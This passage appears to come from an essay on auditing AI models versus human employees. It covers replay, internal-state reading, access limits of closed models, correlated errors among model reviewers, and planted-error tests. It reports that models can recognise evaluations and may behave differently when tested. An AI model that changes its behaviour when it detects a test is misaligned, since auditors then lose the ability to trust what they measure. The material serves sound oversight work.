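|---|---|---|
| Observing messages and records | What was available and passed on, apart from private conversations and memories | The same, and almost complete if the system logs every input |
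| Asking for reasons afterwards | What the person believes, plus background that no record contains | A plausible account, usually based on the transcript |
| Following the reasoning as it happens | What the person is attending to | Text that can affect the answer but may omit important influences |
| Rerunning a decision with a change | Average effects across similar people | The effect on one decision, if the exact version and inputs survive |
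| Reading internal states | No practical equivalent at work | What information is present; testing its use requires an edit |
| Questioning copies | Not possible | How answers vary when no question affects another |
| Comparing versions | Changes over time, mixed with other causes | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Planting known errors | How many the reviewer catches | The same, unless the model recognises the test |

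### Are models easier to audit?

An auditor who has a model's weights, its exact version and every input can test what caused a decision far more directly than with a person, but few auditors have all of these.

Many of the most capable models are closed. Their customers can still delete or swap messages and rerun a task, because that requires access only to the text. But providers often hide the full chain of thought or show only a summary, and many do not let customers restart a model in the middle of its reasoning. Outside auditors then cannot use the method in *Thought Branches*. A provider could run the tests for the auditor or give outside evaluators access under a confidentiality agreement. Either arrangement depends on the provider's cooperation, whereas an employer can usually require its own staff to answer questions.

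Retired versions cause a similar problem, as METR found with the deactivated research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps later tests possible but does not give outsiders the right to run them. A company that relies on a closed model for important decisions could ask for that right in its contract. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the company can store its own copy.

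A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell evaluation transcripts from real use. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, and people reached 0.92. Recognising a test does not by itself change behaviour, and people can also behave differently when watched, as doctors do when handing over patients. But an auditor can restart a model from a saved point in real work, which is impossible with a doctor. The context then looks like ordinary work because it came from ordinary work. As in other replays, unchanged runs serve as the control.

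Auditors increasingly use models to read transcripts, as METR did, and the reader may share the blind spots of the model that wrote them. Repeating the review does not solve this. If the errors of any two reviews have a correlation of r, then n reviews are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 reviews are worth about two. Two human colleagues with the same training can share errors as well, but an organisation rarely has a hundred copies of one colleague checking each other.

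Using a different developer's model helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared many models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The auditor therefore also needs people to read some of the transcripts that every model passed as harmless.

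Planted errors measure more directly how much a model reviewer misses. If the auditor inserts 30 known problems into copies of real transcripts and the reviewer finds them all, its true miss rate for problems of that kind could still be as high as about 10% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).
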